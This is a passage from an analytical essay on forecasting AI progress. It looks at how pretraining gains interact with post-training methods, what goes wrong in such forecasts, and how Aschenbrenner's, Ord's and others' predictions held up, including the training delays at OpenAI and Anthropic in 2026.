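The easiest mistake is to count the tailwind twice. Suppose a forecaster measures recent methods on the newest base model and finds a gain of 3.2. In the example above, that figure already includes the interaction, because the methods would have gained 2 on the old base model and the better base model added 1.2. Using 3.2 as m in the equation, with k at 0.3, gives 7.1 instead of 5.2. Anyone who expresses the gains from methods as "effective compute" risks this error unless the measurement comes from the older base model. A trend in an overall index also already includes the tailwind if pretraining continues as before, so the forecaster needs k only to work out what happens when pretraining speeds up or slows down.

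The opposite error is to keep the tailwind in a forecast after removing its cause. In the discussion *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, one contributor argues that capabilities should continue to grow immensely even if AI investment stays at a constant share of the economy, because better algorithms still multiply effective compute by about 3 each year and better hardware by 1.4. Together, these multiply it by ten every 1.6 years. But Gundlach and colleagues found that most past efficiency gains in pretraining grew with scale. If part of the threefold gain appeared only because training runs were getting larger, that part would shrink once runs grew more slowly. Someone replying in the same discussion accepts much of the argument but expects the boost from compute to weaken substantially unless developers find a new way to scale.

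Delays cause a different mistake. GPT-4 led to the first reasoning model, o1, but OpenAI released them a year and a half apart. A forecaster who compared pretraining and post-training progress within each year would have missed that connection.

For example, suppose pretraining advances by 2 units in the first year and then stops. New methods add 1 unit a year on the old base model, k is 0.3, and developers need a year to adapt their methods to a new base model. Methods then add 1 unit in the first year and 1.6 in each of the next two. Post-training seems to do better once pretraining stops, but the better base model caused the improvement. To avoid this mistake, the forecaster should multiply this year's m by the pretraining progress of a year or two earlier, and try several delays.

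Forecasters can also extend a trend past the point where it must slow down. If a benchmark score rose from 60% to 80% last year, a straight line reaches 100% this year. If the odds of success instead grow by the same factor again, the score reaches only 91%.

Spending on RL has a limit too. Epoch AI's researchers warned in 2025 that post-training's growth rates "likely can't be sustained for much more than a year", according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer. The value of m in 2024 and 2025 is therefore a poor guide to 2027 unless companies find more compute or use it better.

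The equation doesn't limit m, which can grow forever even when s is zero. A forecaster who thinks today's base models have only 3 units of ability left to release should cap m at 3 and raise the cap only when pretraining advances.

### Aschenbrenner's essay after one year

By June 2025, public data were broadly consistent with Aschenbrenner's forecast that training compute, algorithmic efficiency and unhobbling would each contribute about half an order of magnitude of progress a year. Training compute for xAI's Grok 3 was about a third of an order of magnitude above the trend, while recent OpenAI and Anthropic models were a third to a half below it. Algorithmic efficiency appeared to have grown by 0.2 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. The estimate for unhobbling was about 0.56, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 0.9.

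This is a fair result for the total, but it doesn't test whether the parts interact. With s at 1 order a year (compute plus algorithms), m at 0.5 and k at 0.3, the interaction would add only 0.15 orders, too little to detect in a range that wide. Converting new abilities into effective compute also involves a lot of guesswork. For example, RL raised the single-attempt score of DeepSeek's base model on a 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it's hard to say how much extra compute would have produced the same gain.

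Aschenbrenner's overall forecast held up better in 2026 than his even split between compute and algorithms. Extending his compute trend from GPT-4 gives about 9 × 10²⁶ operations for a leading model in mid-2026. Most of that year's Claude models each took fewer than 10²⁶, less than about a ninth as many. Anthropic's progress sped up anyway, so its algorithms and methods must have contributed more than the even split implies.

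Aschenbrenner's essay also called it strikingly plausible that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. In November 2026, thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. That roughly matches the essay's wording, but reaching the milestone on time would not show that the essay was right about the causes.

### The argument that pretraining was dead

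*Situational Awareness* assumed that pretraining would keep improving. A 2025 post, *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, considered how forecasts should change if it did not. Many people had come to expect powerful AI soon because scaling kept working. The post argued that those who now believed pretraining had stalled should reverse much of that shift. It cited GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which had disappointed many people despite using far more compute than their predecessors. It recommended only a partial reversal because longer thinking and better algorithms had turned out to be more powerful than expected.

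The two changes of mind are equal and opposite, as the post treats them, only for someone who thought both outcomes equally likely. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure that pretraining would keep producing gains, and that confirmation would add 2 points to their probability of powerful AI by 2030. Bad news must then subtract 18 points, because the expected change has to be zero (0.9 × 2 = 0.1 × 18). If the evidence really was bad news, confident believers in scaling should therefore have lowered their probabilities by more than the post suggests. A positive k would strengthen this case, because the loss of pretraining would also reduce what they could expect from methods.

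Commenters disputed the evidence. One estimated that the largest training systems had grown from about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022 to 10²⁰ in 2024 and would reach 10²¹ in 2026. On a logarithmic scale, GPT-4.5 was only about a third of the way from GPT-4 to what companies could train by 2028–2030. The same commenter pointed out that nobody had yet seen how well GPT-4.5 would perform as a reasoning model. The interaction test described earlier is missing that score.

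Another reply said that pretraining only has to scale until it produces a base model good enough for RL to turn into an automated AI researcher. On that view, a halt in pretraining scaling would do little harm if current models are already good enough. A third commenter doubted that post-training would scale the same way as pretraining, since RL can be unstable and hard to apply to complex tasks.

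Evidence in 2026 went against the premise that pretraining was dead. OpenAI's log-perplexity began falling about seven times as fast, and forecasters moved their predictions to earlier dates. According to thezvi, many did so in response to METR's report on Anthropic, although much of the evidence had been available for months.

Transformer's October 2025 article did better. It argued that pretraining had paused because companies were short of chips and had found cheaper gains in reasoning. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for months, and did not expect a run of that size until 2027. Pretraining progress did return, though possibly not because of larger runs.

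The post was wrong mostly in its premise, but its conditional advice still holds. A forecaster in 2025 should have split the probability between a permanent end to pretraining progress and a temporary pause, and made a separate forecast for each.

### Had the tailwind halved?

In an early 2026 forum comment, Toby Ord made the more limited claim that the tailwind from pretraining had "roughly halved" since before GPT-4. He wrote that companies had gone from increasing pretraining compute more than tenfold a year to less than threefold, and that each tenfold increase seemed to bring less practical benefit. The slower growth in compute is enough to support his claim on its own, because a threefold increase is about half an order of magnitude.

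Ord uses "tailwind" for the direct push that pretraining gives to AI progress, which is s in the equation, so his claim isn't about the interaction. But the interaction affects what his claim implies. In the toy forecast, halving s reduces total progress by 25% if k is 0 and by 31% if k is 0.3.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ben West asked Ord whether a related prediction that the tailwind "will halve" meant it would halve again with each generation. Ord agreed that the slowdown was not by a constant factor and said it was hard to describe in detail because pretraining, RL and longer thinking each behave differently. The prediction is therefore difficult to score exactly.

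The claim describes the years before 2026 well. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also credits OpenAI's progress in that period almost entirely to post-training. Ord acknowledged that the slump might be temporary, and for OpenAI it was ending at about the time he wrote. But his claim covered only adding more chips, and he treated better pretraining research as a separate source of progress. If research produced most of the 2026 improvement, his claim about compute could still be right.

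### What the delays of 2026 can show

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed a different part of training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in RL on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned RL run on hold. It did so after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Smaller training runs and other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks applies to pretraining.

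In the toy forecast, OpenAI's pause lowers m and Anthropic's delay lowers s. Only Anthropic's delay resembles the halt in this chapter's examples. OpenAI's pause could in principle also test the interaction, if the company ran the delayed RL on a better base model than it would have used before the pause and then compared the gains. But OpenAI also changed its training environments and added monitoring that takes roughly 20% as much compute as the model use being monitored, so any difference in the results could come from those changes.

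Losing six weeks of pretraining progress would lower the two-year index forecast by about 0.6 points without a tailwind and 0.8 with one. That difference of about 0.2 points is too small to distinguish the two views, because pairs of Claude models that probably share a base model differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points. Pretraining would have to stop for about ten of the 24 months before the two forecasts were 1.7 points apart.

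The real effect may be smaller still, because research continues during the delay and the run may start with a better recipe in January. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Lifland's model gives a larger effect for Anthropic's separate plan to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If the company kept to that plan throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later. The two measures aren't directly comparable, since only the second repeats. These figures only show what the model's assumptions imply.

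Outsiders would also struggle to observe the result. As Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 26 had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. The company also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Fable 5.2 in November, so the public record has no gap to study. Anthropic's progress has also recently doubled in speed, which would hide the effect of a few weeks' delay.

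Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. A much longer halt looks unlikely, though, because *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".
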